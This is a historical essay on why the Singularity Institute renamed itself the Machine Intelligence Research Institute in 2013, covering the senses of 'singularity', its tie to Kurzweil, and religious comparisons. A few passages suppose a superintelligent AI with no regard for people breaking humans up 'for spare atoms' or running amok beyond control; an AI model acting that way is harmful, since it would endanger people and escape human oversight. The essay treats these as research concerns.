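# What the word "Singularity" cost the Singularity Institute, and its 2013 renaming as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

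## The Singularity Institute and the meanings of its name

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organization in Berkeley, California, that studies how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm once it surpasses humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher aged 20, founded it on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. For its first twelve and a half years it was named the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which the staff later shortened to Singularity Institute (SI). Joshua Fox, who had followed the institute since 2005, recalled in *The Singularity Wars* that he found the full name clunky and for months kept typing siai.org, the address of the Self Insurance Association of Illinois.

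By 2012 the staff believed that the word "singularity" was turning away people they wanted to reach, and on 30 January 2013 they announced the institute's present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Whether they were right about the word depends a good deal on what people took it to mean. By then it had at least three meanings, and the institute did not use the best-known one.

### An institute to build a superintelligence

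The founders used "the Singularity" to mean a particular event, the technological creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed to bring this about by having programmers write a "seed AI", a program at first less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself. Each redesign would make it better at the next one, until it passed human ability. Yudkowsky wanted this done by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he expected nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) to become capable of wiping out humanity around then and wanted the AI to arrive first.

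The plan needed an organization, which Yudkowsky wanted mainly to pay one or two full-time developers, apply to foundations for grants, and accept tax-deductible donations from sympathizers. He already called it a "Singularity Institute". The rest of the eventual name, "for Artificial Intelligence", specified the method for reaching greater-than-human intelligence. People in these circles also discussed enhancing the brain or wiring it to computers, but Yudkowsky argued that AI was the best candidate.

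At first, the name described the institute's purpose fairly literally. In September 2000 the transhumanist writer Natasha Vita-More asked on a mailing list whether the new institute meant to do research on the coming Singularity or to "exercise a belief system". "Neither," Yudkowsky (2000) answered. "We're here to build the superintelligence." The following year, when the institute became a tax-exempt charity, Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity".

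*The Plan to Singularity* also discusses possible audiences for its ideas. Yudkowsky wanted to win over internet tycoons and open-source programmers first, then science-fiction fans and readers of *Wired*. He worried about how politicians, television reporters, televangelists and truck drivers who had lost their jobs would react. Neither list includes university scientists. The omission is limited evidence of his priorities, because he declared large parts of the plan obsolete within months and by 2001 was asking academics as well as futurists to comment on his work. Still, when the institute put the word "Singularity" in its name, he was thinking mainly about technology enthusiasts, and the word appealed to them.

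### From building to preventing harm

Yudkowsky at first saw little need to worry about what a superintelligence would want. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky 2000, revised April 2001), he recalled having been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", which he had taken to mean kind and loving towards people. By the time of the revision he was less sure. A mind far more capable than ours could have no reason to be fond of us, in which case, as he put it, we might be broken up for spare atoms.

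His answer was "Friendly AI", the institute's term for advanced AI designed to have reliably good effects on people. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky treated making an AI friendly as a separate problem from making it intelligent. A programmer who knows how to make a mind still has to work out what goals to give it, and how to make those goals last while it rewrites itself. The institute published the paper in June 2001, less than a year after its founding.

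The change in aims took much longer. In October 2002, *Major site upgrade at singinst.org* (Yudkowsky, 2002) announced new pages for the institute's website, including one titled "Why Work Toward the Singularity". By May 2004, *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004), the new executive director's bulletin to supporters, was describing the institute as "a nonprofit and community for humane AI research".

The institute's official statements of purpose, collected by Timelines Wiki, changed in the same direction. From 2000 to 2006 its purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 it wrote of developing AI that was "safe, stable, and self-modifying". From 2010 it aimed to develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, foster a community of researchers, and improve humanity's odds of surviving future technology in general. In 2013 it emphasized ensuring that smarter-than-human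 intelligence has a positive impact, whoever creates it. The last item on the 2013 list was still to build such a system "as necessary", so the institute had not entirely dropped its founders' original project. But by about 2010 it was mostly warning people about badly made superintelligence, while still using the name its founders had chosen for a project to build one.

### Three senses of "singularity"

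In September 2007 Yudkowsky (2007) complained in a post on the institute's blog that people were mashing three different ideas into "Singularity paste". He distinguished them as the intelligence explosion, the event horizon and accelerating change.

The intelligence explosion is the oldest of these meanings. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky traced it to a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. The argument starts from the premise that intelligence is the source of technology. If people use technology to make a mind smarter than their own, that mind can make better technology, including a still better mind, and the process can repeat. The strong form of the claim is that this becomes a runaway process. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, whose course depends on whether each step sets off, on average, more or fewer than one further step. If each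 improvement leads on average to 0.9 further improvements of similar size, the chain dies out after a total of about ten (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). If the average stays above one, the chain keeps growing until something physical stops it.

The event horizon meaning comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who gave the word "singularity" its technological meaning. Vinge (1993) predicted in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." Yudkowsky took from Vinge the idea that nobody can predict what a superhuman mind will do without being at least as smart, so foresight stops when such a mind appears. In the same way, to know where IBM's chess computer Deep Blue will move next, you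 would have to play chess as well as it does.

Accelerating change is the thesis of Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for reading machines and music synthesizers. Kurzweil argues that the next few decades will bring more change than the last few, contrary to what people expect, because advances in technology speed up further advances. He claims that information technologies improve exponentially, along curves smooth enough to support dated forecasts, and that they will have transformed human life by about 2045. He emphasizes the pace of technology as a whole and treats a smarter-than-human machine as one milestone, whereas for Good and Vinge it was the entire subject.

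Yudkowsky thought the modest versions of the three ideas supported one another, though their strong versions conflict. He listed himself with Good under the intelligence explosion, which is what the institute's staff meant by "Singularity" in the years before the renaming.

The institute's definition had not always been so clear. In April 2004 the blogger Nicolas Nova copied out the version then on its website. As Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, reproduced it, the Singularity is named after the center of a black hole, where physics breaks down, because "our model of the future breaks down" in the same way once smarter minds exist. This is almost entirely Vinge's idea. The early institute seems to have taken the word and the event from Vinge and the mechanism, a self-improving seed AI, from Good. It seems to have had little need to distinguish the two ideas, and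 a careful reader of the website could have come away with either.

### Kurzweil's book and what the public heard

Kurzweil was using the word by early 2001, when he described the Singularity on his new website as technological change so rapid that it would amount to a rupture in human history. His 2005 bestseller, *The Singularity Is Near*, led people to associate the word with him. Five years later, *The Intelligent Universe*, a report in the magazine Maisonneuve, opened by saying that readers who knew the term had probably heard it together with Kurzweil's name. This is a journalist's guess, and the article gets at least one fact about the institute wrong, calling Tyler Emerson a co-founder when he arrived as executive director in 2004. The guess is still very plausible. When Kurzweil's book came out, Good's paper was forty years old and Vinge's had appeared in a symposium volume, whereas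 Kurzweil had a large commercial publisher and often appeared on television.

The institute's own people helped Kurzweil. In August 2005 Emerson posted a message, *Ray Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near*, offering advance signed copies of the book to readers of SL4, the mailing list where the institute's early supporters had gathered. He quoted a review that described the Singularity as a period of very rapid technological progress around 2045. Kurzweil became an adviser to the institute and then a member of its board. He may have had little involvement as a board member. A commenter under *The Singularity Wars* who had read the board's minutes thought Kurzweil had not known he was on the board for most of his time on it.

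The meaning of "singularitarian" also changed. According to the Alignment Forum, Mark Plus coined the word, which at first meant someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky narrowed it to people who act to bring a singularity about. Kurzweil then widened it to include anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. The term usually means someone who expects a technological singularity and believes that people should bring it about or steer it.

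Singularitarians overlapped with a broader and older group, the transhumanists, who favor using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and fixed intelligence. Transhumanists need not expect a singularity, and some may care only about life extension or better memory. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his circle had inherited its fascination with technology from the transhumanists, and outsiders seldom had reason to distinguish the two groups.

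### The institute by 2012

The institute had three main ways of reaching people. One was scholarly writing. Yudkowsky contributed chapters to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 volume that the philosopher Nick Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. In 2009 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig mentioned Yudkowsky and Friendly AI in the third edition of their standard AI textbook, which was significant recognition for an institute whose best-known researcher had no PhD.

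The Singularity Summit, an annual public conference that the institute launched with Kurzweil in 2006, reached far more people. Its speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them, and only some discussed the intelligence explosion.

LessWrong, a community blog about clear thinking, came out of essays Yudkowsky had been writing for *Overcoming Bias*, economist Robin Hanson's blog. Yudkowsky set up LessWrong in February 2009, partly to find people who could think soberly about the future of AI. Many of the institute's visiting fellows first heard of it through LessWrong.

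Yudkowsky remained the institute's central thinker, though he did not run it. Michael Vassar became president in early 2009 and was its public representative until 2012, when he left to co-found MetaMed, a company selling personalized medical research. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. He worked to make the institute more professional, and it changed its name while he was director. Much of the inside testimony about the old name comes from him, and he was defending the decision to change it as well as describing it.

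Most of the dates in the list below come from Timelines Wiki. One of its summary tables puts the renaming in 2012, but its dated entry agrees with the announcement of 30 January 2013 (MIRI, 2013).

- 27 July 2000: Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.
- June 2001: the institute publishes *Creating Friendly AI*.
- February 2005: the institute moves from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area.
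- 2005: Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*.
- 13 May 2006: the first Singularity Summit takes place at Stanford University.
- September 2007: Yudkowsky separates the three senses of "singularity".
- February 2009: Yudkowsky starts LessWrong and Vassar announces himself as president. In the same month Riikonen (2009), in *Google, NASA and Kurzweil to found "Singularity University"*, passes on a *Financial Times* report of a new school for futurists with Kurzweil at its head.
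- November 2011: Muehlhauser becomes executive director.
- 11 May 2012: Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, publishes a long critique of the institute.
- 13–14 October 2012: the institute holds its last Singularity Summit.
- 6 December 2012: Singularity University announces that it has acquired the Summit.
- 30 January 2013: the institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
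- 28 February 2013: MIRI (2013) opens its new website, with a design meant to reflect a shift away from "movement-building".
- 7 March 2013: Muehlhauser (2013), in *March Newsletter*, tells supporters that the old email addresses at singinst.org and singularity.org no longer work.

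## How the name tied the institute to Kurzweil's forecasts

In June 2012 Muehlhauser asked LessWrong readers to suggest a new name for the institute. *Suggest alternate names for the “Singularity Institute”* opens with a story that explains why. A potential supporter had come across the institute's website and wanted to know whether its mission was worth caring about. He sent the institute's short summary of its case to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher replied with a critique of Kurzweil's technology curves.

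Muehlhauser thought the researcher had seen the word "Singularity" and apparently not read the summary. He wrote that the summary contained nothing about accelerating change and that the institute's researchers tended to be "Moore's Law agnostics". (Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is the best known of the trends behind Kurzweil's forecasts.) If he was right, an AI expert had rejected the institute without considering its argument, and a possible supporter had received a rebuttal of an argument that someone else had made.

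Muehlhauser also had a friend in Britain who was willing to make the institute's case about the risks of AI, but never used the word "singularity" when he did. The people he knew thought the accelerating-change singularity was "a bit mental".

This evidence is thin, because Muehlhauser named nobody, did not quote the critique, and could only guess why the researcher had written it. One reader protested that the institute was considering an expensive and risky change on the basis of "mere anecdote". Another added a case from outside the staff, of a "prestigious academic type", also unnamed, who had dismissed the institute out of hand because of its name.

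Such cases may still have been much more common than the few that reached Muehlhauser, and the institute had no way of counting them. As one commenter pointed out, the institute could answer a mistaken critique only if the person who had asked for it got in touch. Someone who trusted the expert had no reason to do that.

The confusion could also make the institute look better. One of its harshest critics in the thread admitted to having mixed up Yudkowsky with Kurzweil and credited Yudkowsky with writing character-recognition software.

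### Two arguments about growth

Kurzweil's argument is about how technology improves over time. In its simplest form, let C(t) be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys t years from now. If it doubles every T years, then

C(t) = C₀ · 2^(t/T)

where C₀ is what the money buys today. With a doubling time of two years, the same money buys 32 times as much after ten years. A forecaster can extend the curve until it reaches whatever amount of computing a human mind seems to need, and read off a date. The obvious way to attack such a forecast is to argue that the doublings will slow down. If T rises to four years, the gain over ten years falls from 32 times to less than six.

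The intelligence explosion is about a machine that does its own research. What matters is how much a gain in the machine's ability speeds up the next gain, which a simple equation can express:

dI/dt = k · I^a

Here I is the machine's ability at AI research as a multiple of its ability at the start, so I(0) = 1. The constant k sets how fast it improves at first. The exponent a sets how strongly greater ability speeds up improvement. This is an illustration, not the institute's own model. Taking k = 0.1 a year, so that the machine always begins by improving at 10% a year, the results depend heavily on a:

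| Exponent a | Ability after 5 years | Ability after 9 years | Time for first doubling | Time for second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 10 | 5 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years |

When a = 2, the solution is I = 1/(1 − 0.1t). Each doubling takes half as long as the last, and I goes to infinity at year ten. No real machine would become infinitely capable, but the equation doesn't show what would stop the growth or when. When a = 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last, and nothing dramatic happens. After five years, it would be hard to tell this case from a = 1, and even a = 2 would be only modestly ahead.

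In the middle row, where a = 1, self-improvement produces an ordinary exponential with a doubling time of 6.9 years. Kurzweil's curve has the same shape, so the shape of a graph alone doesn't show which theory someone holds. The theories differ in what drives the growth (a whole economy's technology, or one machine's work on itself) and in whether a could be greater than one.

A slowdown in Moore's law changes T but not a, which depends on whether a smarter researcher finds improvements faster than the remaining ones get harder to find. Slower chips might well reduce k, but halving k in the a = 2 case only moves the blow-up from year ten to year twenty. Even a correct critique of Kurzweil's curves could therefore fail to refute the institute's main argument.

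The summary the researcher received was almost certainly MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, since a commenter in the thread quoted a line from its opening paragraph. In it, the institute described the same balance in words. Each improvement makes an AI better at finding more improvements, but using up the easy ones makes further progress harder. The institute conceded that the resulting rate was "hard to estimate" but gave reasons to expect it to be high. One was that human minds were merely the first ones clever enough to build a technological civilization and are probably far from the best possible design, so an AI should find plenty to improve.

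A skeptical AI researcher could have attacked this directly by arguing, for instance, that AI research gets harder so quickly that a is well below one, or that a machine good at research would still have to wait for slow experiments. The institute would have had to take such a reply seriously, and the would-be supporter would have learned something from it.

### What critics doubted in Kurzweil's forecasts

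Kurzweil's forecasts were unusually specific. *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (Yudkowsky, 2006) is a mailing-list post forwarding the announcement of the first Singularity Summit. In the announcement, Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. By the 2040s, he said, "our civilization will be billions of times more intelligent". He based these predictions on models of technology development that he said he had used successfully for more than 25 years.

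Much of the public doubt was about how strange the predictions sounded. A *Fortune* profile, O'Keefe's *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (2007), described Kurzweil's forecasts that within a couple of decades, cell-sized robots in the bloodstream would enhance people's brains and people's minds would be uploaded to computers. O'Keefe thought that most people who said such things would have their sanity questioned, whereas Kurzweil had twice been invited to dinner at Bill Gates's house. In early 2011 Religion Dispatches' *The Cult of Kurzweil* recalled a time when Kurzweil had counted as a fringe figure, and judged it "totally unclear" whether he and his supporters were right. The same essay cited a roboticist who found it "a little disturbing" that *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, had given the Singularity a special issue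 in 2008. This was only one unnamed roboticist, but Muehlhauser was worried about this sort of reaction from inside technical fields.

Kurzweil thought events had proved his critics wrong. When he joined Google as a director of engineering in December 2012, The Fonecast's *Ray Kurzweil is joining Google* (2012) quoted him on two predictions he had made in 1999, self-driving cars and phones that answer questions. People had called these unrealistic, but a decade or so later Google had demonstrated the cars and its customers were asking their phones questions. This is reasonable evidence of his judgment about products, but weaker evidence for the forecasts that mattered most to the institute, because predicting the next decade's gadgets well doesn't show that he could use a curve of computing power to date the arrival of a human-level mind.

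The forecasts seem to me weakest in the step from computing power to minds, and the institute had also pointed to that gap.

MIRI wrote in its summary that AI was probably a software problem needing new insight, "not a hardware problem which will fall to Moore's Law". Someone with a computer as powerful as a brain would still have to work out what program to run on it. The institute also declined to forecast any date, and said that instead of "storytelling" it preferred analysis in which each claimed detail had its own support. It did not name Kurzweil there, but its objection to storytelling applies to detailed forecasts like his. A forecast with five independent parts, each 80% likely, has only about a one in three chance of being entirely true.

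So an AI researcher who objected that Kurzweil went too easily from chips to minds would have been agreeing with the institute.

### Where the institute still relied on hardware

Muehlhauser's defense has limits. Although the institute did not extrapolate Kurzweil's curves, it expected hardware to keep improving and used this expectation in two places.

One argument was that an intelligence explosion might be sudden. If software is the bottleneck, computers will keep getting cheaper while programmers look for the missing insight. When they find it, there may be enough spare hardware to run many copies of the AI at high speed. MIRI cited a semiconductor industry roadmap in support. This argument does depend on how quickly computing power doubles. If the software takes twenty years to arrive and computing power doubles every two years, the AI's makers will get about 1,000 times as much computing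 for their money as they do today. If it doubles every four years, they will get 32 times as much. The feedback would still occur, but with far less hardware available, so evidence that Moore's law was ending would have weakened the case for suddenness.

The other was timing. The institute thought nobody could be confident that AI would arrive in the next several decades, but it wanted people to allow for the possibility. It listed five advantages that earlier researchers had lacked: better algorithms, more industry spending, huge datasets, insights from neuroscience, and hardware fast enough for computation-heavy methods. The urgency of the institute's work depended on when AI might come, so a critique of hardware trends was relevant even though hardware was only one of the five advantages.

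The institute had also cited Kurzweil itself. In the abstract of the summary's paper version, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) introduced Good's intelligence explosion and wrote that later authors had called it "the Singularity", citing Kurzweil's 2005 book and Vinge's 1993 paper. The web version has the same citation in its notes. Yudkowsky had complained three years earlier about people who conflated the different senses of the word, but here he and his co-authors presented Kurzweil's Singularity as another name for Good's idea.

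One commenter in the June 2012 thread suspected that the AI researcher had read or at least skimmed the summary. The summary's opening describes an AI that would "snowball, creating a cascade of self-improvements", which sounded to the commenter a lot like accelerating change. The suspicion is reasonable. An expert who read about snowballing progress under the heading "the Singularity", with Kurzweil in the notes, could have criticized Kurzweil's curves in good faith.

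### Kurzweil's place at the institute

The institute's connection with Kurzweil went back at least to May 2001, when his website KurzweilAI.net published the institute's short paper *What is Friendly AI?* and brought it new attention. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the institute, reports this. It also says that the popularity of Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, helped the institute grow, and that he joined the advisory board in late 2004. An unsigned encyclopedia article on a blog is a weak source, though there is no obvious reason why it would be wrong on these points.

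Kurzweil's role in the Singularity Summit was more visible. In 2006 he gave the keynote and KurzweilAI.net co-sponsored the event. Accounts of who started the conference vary. Emerson wrote to Fight Aging! at the time that it was a Stanford event that the institute only co-sponsored (*The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*). Two later accounts name Kurzweil as a founder. The institute's press release *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) lists him with Emerson and the investor Peter Thiel, while *Singularity Summit*, a page on MIRI's website, lists him with Thiel and the institute itself.

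His time on the board is harder to date. By January 2008 the institute's staff counted him as one of five directors. Fox, in *The Singularity Wars*, first gave his dates as 2007 to 2010, taken from Wikipedia. The commenter who doubted that Kurzweil knew of his seat thought Kurzweil had attended one board meeting at most, and blamed a miscommunication with Emerson. The commenter had not been at the institute in those years, and said so. Fox then edited the passage to say that Kurzweil served "in varying capacities" up to 2010. In April 2011 *Singularity Institute* (2011), another blog's copy of the Wikipedia article, still listed him as a director.

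How active Kurzweil was hardly mattered to the institute's reputation, because outsiders who looked up the directors found his name but could not tell how many meetings he attended.

The institute's publicity mixed Kurzweil's ideas with its own. The 2006 announcement defined the Singularity as a "hypothesized creation of superintelligence as technology accelerates over the coming decades", which combines both theories. It then quoted Kurzweil's definition, which concerns the pace of technological change. Near the end, the list of topics included Yudkowsky's question of how people can shape the intelligence explosion. A journalist working from this document could easily have missed that the two men meant different things. The 2008 release said that Kurzweil would update his predictions. It also quoted Vinge, beginning with his remark that accelerating progress had been "the central feature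 of this century".

Journalists blended the two. Reporting on the 2009 Summit, Forbes (2009) described the Singularity as the time when technology progresses so rapidly that machine intelligence "melds with and surpasses human intelligence". Xconomy's *The Singularity Summit* (2010), a notice on a technology news site, described the Singularity Institute as "founded in 2006 by Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel". The notice named the wrong founders and gave a date six years too late, apparently because the writer had confused the institute with its conference. Anyone who believed it would have had good reason to look in Kurzweil's book for the institute's views.

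### Why explaining the difference could backfire

The institute could have tried to correct the mistake each time it came up, and Yudkowsky had written a careful explanation of the three senses of "Singularity" in 2007. One commenter in the thread thought such explanations could make matters worse. Someone who already associated the Singularity with technology curves, and thought the people who cared about them were "loony", would hear that there were several kinds of singularity and that the institute believed in a different one. That person would then dismiss the distinction as "internal doctrinal squabbling" that wasn't worth looking into.

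To see why the difference between T and a matters, the listener had to think seriously about self-improving machines for several minutes. An AI researcher who had dismissed the summary on sight was not going to do that. Explaining the difference also required the institute to begin by talking about Kurzweil, which strengthened the association it was trying to break.

Readers suggested simpler remedies than a new name. One wanted a tagline under the institute's name, such as "Pioneering safe-AI research", and a summary that introduced the dangers of a smarter-than-human machine before the intelligence explosion. This reader argued that such a machine would need to be safe whether or not it improved itself explosively. Another proposed a one-sentence disclaimer near the top, but worried that it might only remind people of Kurzweil. These changes would have been easy to make, and the reordered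 summary in particular might have helped the AI researcher, but they would not have helped the British friend, whose acquaintances had formed their opinion of the word without ever visiting the website.

Another commenter was inclined to write back to the researcher, agree completely that Kurzweil's argument had no merit, and recommend something better to read. This could have worked well with a single correspondent, but it would have been awkward as a public position because the institute had for years invited Kurzweil to give the keynote at its conference.

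## "Rapture of the nerds": the comparison with religion

Some critics compared people who expected a singularity with evangelical Christians who expect the Rapture, when they believe Christ will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. Unlike AI researchers who attacked Kurzweil's curves, these critics were not arguing about technology. The best-known form of the comparison is the phrase "rapture of the nerds". It is a joke about the singularity in general, so anyone could apply it to an organization called the Singularity Institute without knowing what the institute did.

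### Where the phrase came from

Writers usually credit the phrase "rapture of the nerds" to the Scottish science-fiction novelist Ken MacLeod. *The Coming Superbrain* (Markoff, 2009) did so in the New York Times. The earliest documented use, with slightly different wording, is in MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*. *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (Shalizi, 1999), a review of the novel, quoted it as "the Rapture for nerds".

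MacLeod may not have invented the phrase. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), an online discussion with readers, the novelist Charles Stross said that MacLeod claimed to have picked it up elsewhere, though Stross couldn't remember where. The phrase therefore dates from 1998 or earlier.

Stross and his fellow novelist Cory Doctorow did a good deal to spread the phrase. They used it as the joint title of two comic novellas, and Doctorow admitted in *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)* (2004), a note on his website, that they had "nicked" it from MacLeod. By February 2006 a commenter on the writer Benjamin Rosenbaum's blog could use it without explanation, asking whether Nerd Hell is other people if the Singularity is the Rapture of the Nerds (Rosenbaum 2006). In September 2012, less than six weeks before the institute's last Summit, Tor Books published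 the novellas with a new third part as a novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds*. Its hero, Huw, hates technology and sits on a jury that decides which inventions to release.

Neither novelist despised the people he was joking about. Doctorow told the same discussion that the book had "a kind of measured ambivalence, rather than raw contempt", and Stross called himself "a skeptic, not a hater". Stross was harsher by 2018, when he called transhumanism a "warmed-over Christian heresy" in *dude you broke the future*. Their earlier fiction may even have won the singularity some believers. *There and Back Again*, a paper by the religion scholar Robert Geraci, argued that Stross's *Accelerando* and Doctorow's *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* made radical ideas about the future seem normal and so encouraged readers to believe in them.

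### The engineers' magazine

The comparison with religion mattered more once people in technical fields took it up. As a joke among science-fiction readers, it would not have done the institute much harm. IEEE Spectrum opened its June 2008 special issue on the singularity with an editorial titled *Waiting for the Rapture*.

The editorial began with the longing to escape death, which people have felt in every culture. It said singularitarians believed that within several decades they would be able to upload their minds into computers and never face death or illness, so it was no surprise that people called the singularity "the rapture of the geeks". It criticized their reasoning on several grounds, including a poor grasp of neuroscience and extrapolations that readers had to take on trust. Its main complaint was that singularitarians always predicted the breakthroughs would come soon enough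 for them to hope to live forever.

The writer conceded more than the title suggests. The editorial describes the brain as a very powerful and very odd computer and says engineers will eventually be able to re-create its functions in a machine, but objects to the idea that this will happen within 25 years. The writer also acknowledged that some versions of the singularity "dispense with the life-everlasting stuff".

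The institute's version was nearly one of these, since its argument about self-improving machines did not need anyone to live forever. But the editorial attributes the idea that machines might turn on humans only to science-fiction writers, and names Kurzweil as the leading spokesman for the life-everlasting version. It also mentions an annual conference at Stanford, presumably the Singularity Summit, which had started there. An engineer who had read nothing else on the subject would have connected the Summit with immortality, without learning that its organizers worried about AI killing people.

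The rest of the issue was friendlier. In *IEEE Special Report On the Singularity*, a post on the technology news site Slashdot, jbcarr83 (2008) judged that most of the articles supported the view that a singularity would happen. But an essayist mocked the whole issue by suggesting that it be read with "Flying Spaghetti Monster", the god of a parody religion, in place of "Singularity", according to a long quotation in *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2010), a discussion on the website MetaFilter. Later in 2008, TechNewsWorld's *Technological Singularity*, an opinion piece about the institute's conference in San Jose, opened with the phrase "rapture of the nerds" and remarked that such derision had not kept away an estimated 500 enthusiasts.

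### Eric Horvitz's remark

Eric Horvitz's comparison was probably more damaging, although he did not use the phrase. Horvitz was a researcher at Microsoft and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society. In February 2009 he gathered leading AI researchers at Asilomar, California, to discuss the long-term effects of their work. Five months later he discussed the meeting in the *New York Times* article "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man" (2009). "Technologists are replacing religion," he said, and their ideas were "resonating in some ways with the same idea of the Rapture".

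Horvitz's panel planned to assess whether people might lose control of intelligent machines, and he thought it might be sensible to do some research in high-security laboratories. He also said computer scientists had to respond to the idea of superintelligent machines and AI systems running amok. Much of this was close to what the institute was asking for. But Horvitz felt his field had to make some sort of statement because of "the rising voice of the technorati", so he seems to have seen the enthusiasts as people scientists needed to answer rather than as possible colleagues.

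The researchers at Asilomar mostly discounted the idea of a highly centralized superintelligence, but not all of them thought the singularity was silly. David McAllester, a machine-learning researcher who took part, said that computers would definitely out-think people eventually, possibly within the next couple of decades, according to *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer and critic of the idea, thought it was common among computer scientists. He compared the Singularity books in their departments to the Rapture images in an evangelical bookstore, according to The Illusion of More's *At World's End*. If Lanier was right, the word "singularity" did not put off every technical reader, but computer scientists interested in the idea had a reason to be discreet about it.

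The newspaper article does not mention the institute, but it mentions Kurzweil and the new Singularity University straight after the Rapture remark, and a reader could easily have assumed that the Singularity Institute was connected to them. The remark also spread without much of its context. Strudelkugel called it "the money quote" in a Slashdot post that reused the newspaper's headline, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, and the Catholic magazine Commonweal reprinted it.

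### The Verge at the last Summit

On 22 October 2012, nine days after the institute's last Summit began, the technology news site The Verge published a long report on it by Ben Popper. The headline paired the phrase "Rapture of the nerds" with the question of whether the Singularity would turn people into gods or end the human race.

Lifeboat Foundation's *Circa 2012* reproduces what appear to be the report's opening paragraphs. They describe an audience of Google and IBM engineers, hedge-fund analysts and defense contractors, who had each paid $795 to attend for two days. Google's director of research, Peter Norvig, spoke about probabilistic logic, and the Nobel prize-winning economist Daniel Kahneman spoke about biases in human judgment. The careers of these people depended on empirical proof, but their conversation kept returning to the meaning of life.

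Popper quoted a first-time attendee who called Kurzweil's arrival on stage "definitely a Jesus moment". He wrote that he had not come away thinking the institute was "some kind of apocalyptic cult". But he also wrote that it had appealed to fear when asking for support, and that making a religion of rationality could lead very smart people to embrace insane-sounding ideas.

The institute's supporters disagreed about how bad this was. One wondered how many readers would remember, a week later, that the sentence about the cult had contained the word "didn't". Another thought the article unusually accurate for the press and guessed that an editor had chosen the headline. A third disputed several of the article's quotations. The first supporter had a point, because anyone who saw only the headline got the religious comparison without Popper's denial. The editor could hardly have used that headline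 for a conference on AI safety run by an organization with a plainer name.

None of this coverage shows how many people the comparison put off. The best evidence of its effect on anyone is *Singularity Summit: a brief review* (2009), a blog post by the artist behind the webcomic *Dresden Codak*. The institute had invited the artist, who had drawn a story about the singularity, to the 2009 Summit. The artist admitted to having had "a lurking fear" that the audience would be science-fiction geeks hoping for a "nerd rapture", but lost it after meeting them and deciding that everyone else in the room was probably cleverer. Even a sympathetic guest had feared something like a religious meeting, and a less curious person might have stayed away and kept that impression.

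### The argument from wishes

People who made the joke seldom spelled out an argument. The editorial in IEEE Spectrum comes closest, and its reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Belief in a coming singularity resembles religious belief in the end times. Both promise a sudden transformation, soon, that will free believers from death.
2. People believe in the end times because they want to, and not because of evidence.
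3. So people who expect a singularity probably believe in it because they want to.
4. We should give little credence to things that people believe for that reason.

Conclusion: we should give little credence to the singularity.

The resemblance in the first premise is partial. During the 2009 Summit, a reader told the writer covering it for The New Atlantis (2009), a conservative journal of technology and society, that the Singularity and the Rapture were "pretty much the same thing". The writer, a critic of transhumanism, mostly agreed, but pointed out that transhumanists want to bring about their Rapture themselves. This difference is important because an AI researcher can ask how a self-improving machine would work and find a flaw in the answer, whereas an outsider can't inspect God's plans. Singularitarians also made this point, sometimes under titles like *Rapture of the Nerds, Not*.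 One said that if the singularity was a religion, it was the only one with "a plausible mechanism of action".

Some evidence supports the third step. A contributor to an online discussion of Vinge's essay warned about the long history of people hoping for salvation outside ordinary society, then said he believed in a coming singularity himself because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He was thinking of the spread of nuclear and biological weapons. A reporter at the 2012 Summit wrote in Mic's *Human Immortality* that many attendees seemed to expect the singularity to bring a future free of inequality, and that people project their deepest hopes onto whatever they can't know. This is a good criticism of the event-horizon sense of the word, because if nobody can predict what happens after a superhuman mind appears, nobody has grounds to predict paradise.

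Still, the resemblance could come from a habit of expecting a radically different future, which centuries of Christianity may have left in Western culture. A person could pick up that habit without being especially afraid of death.

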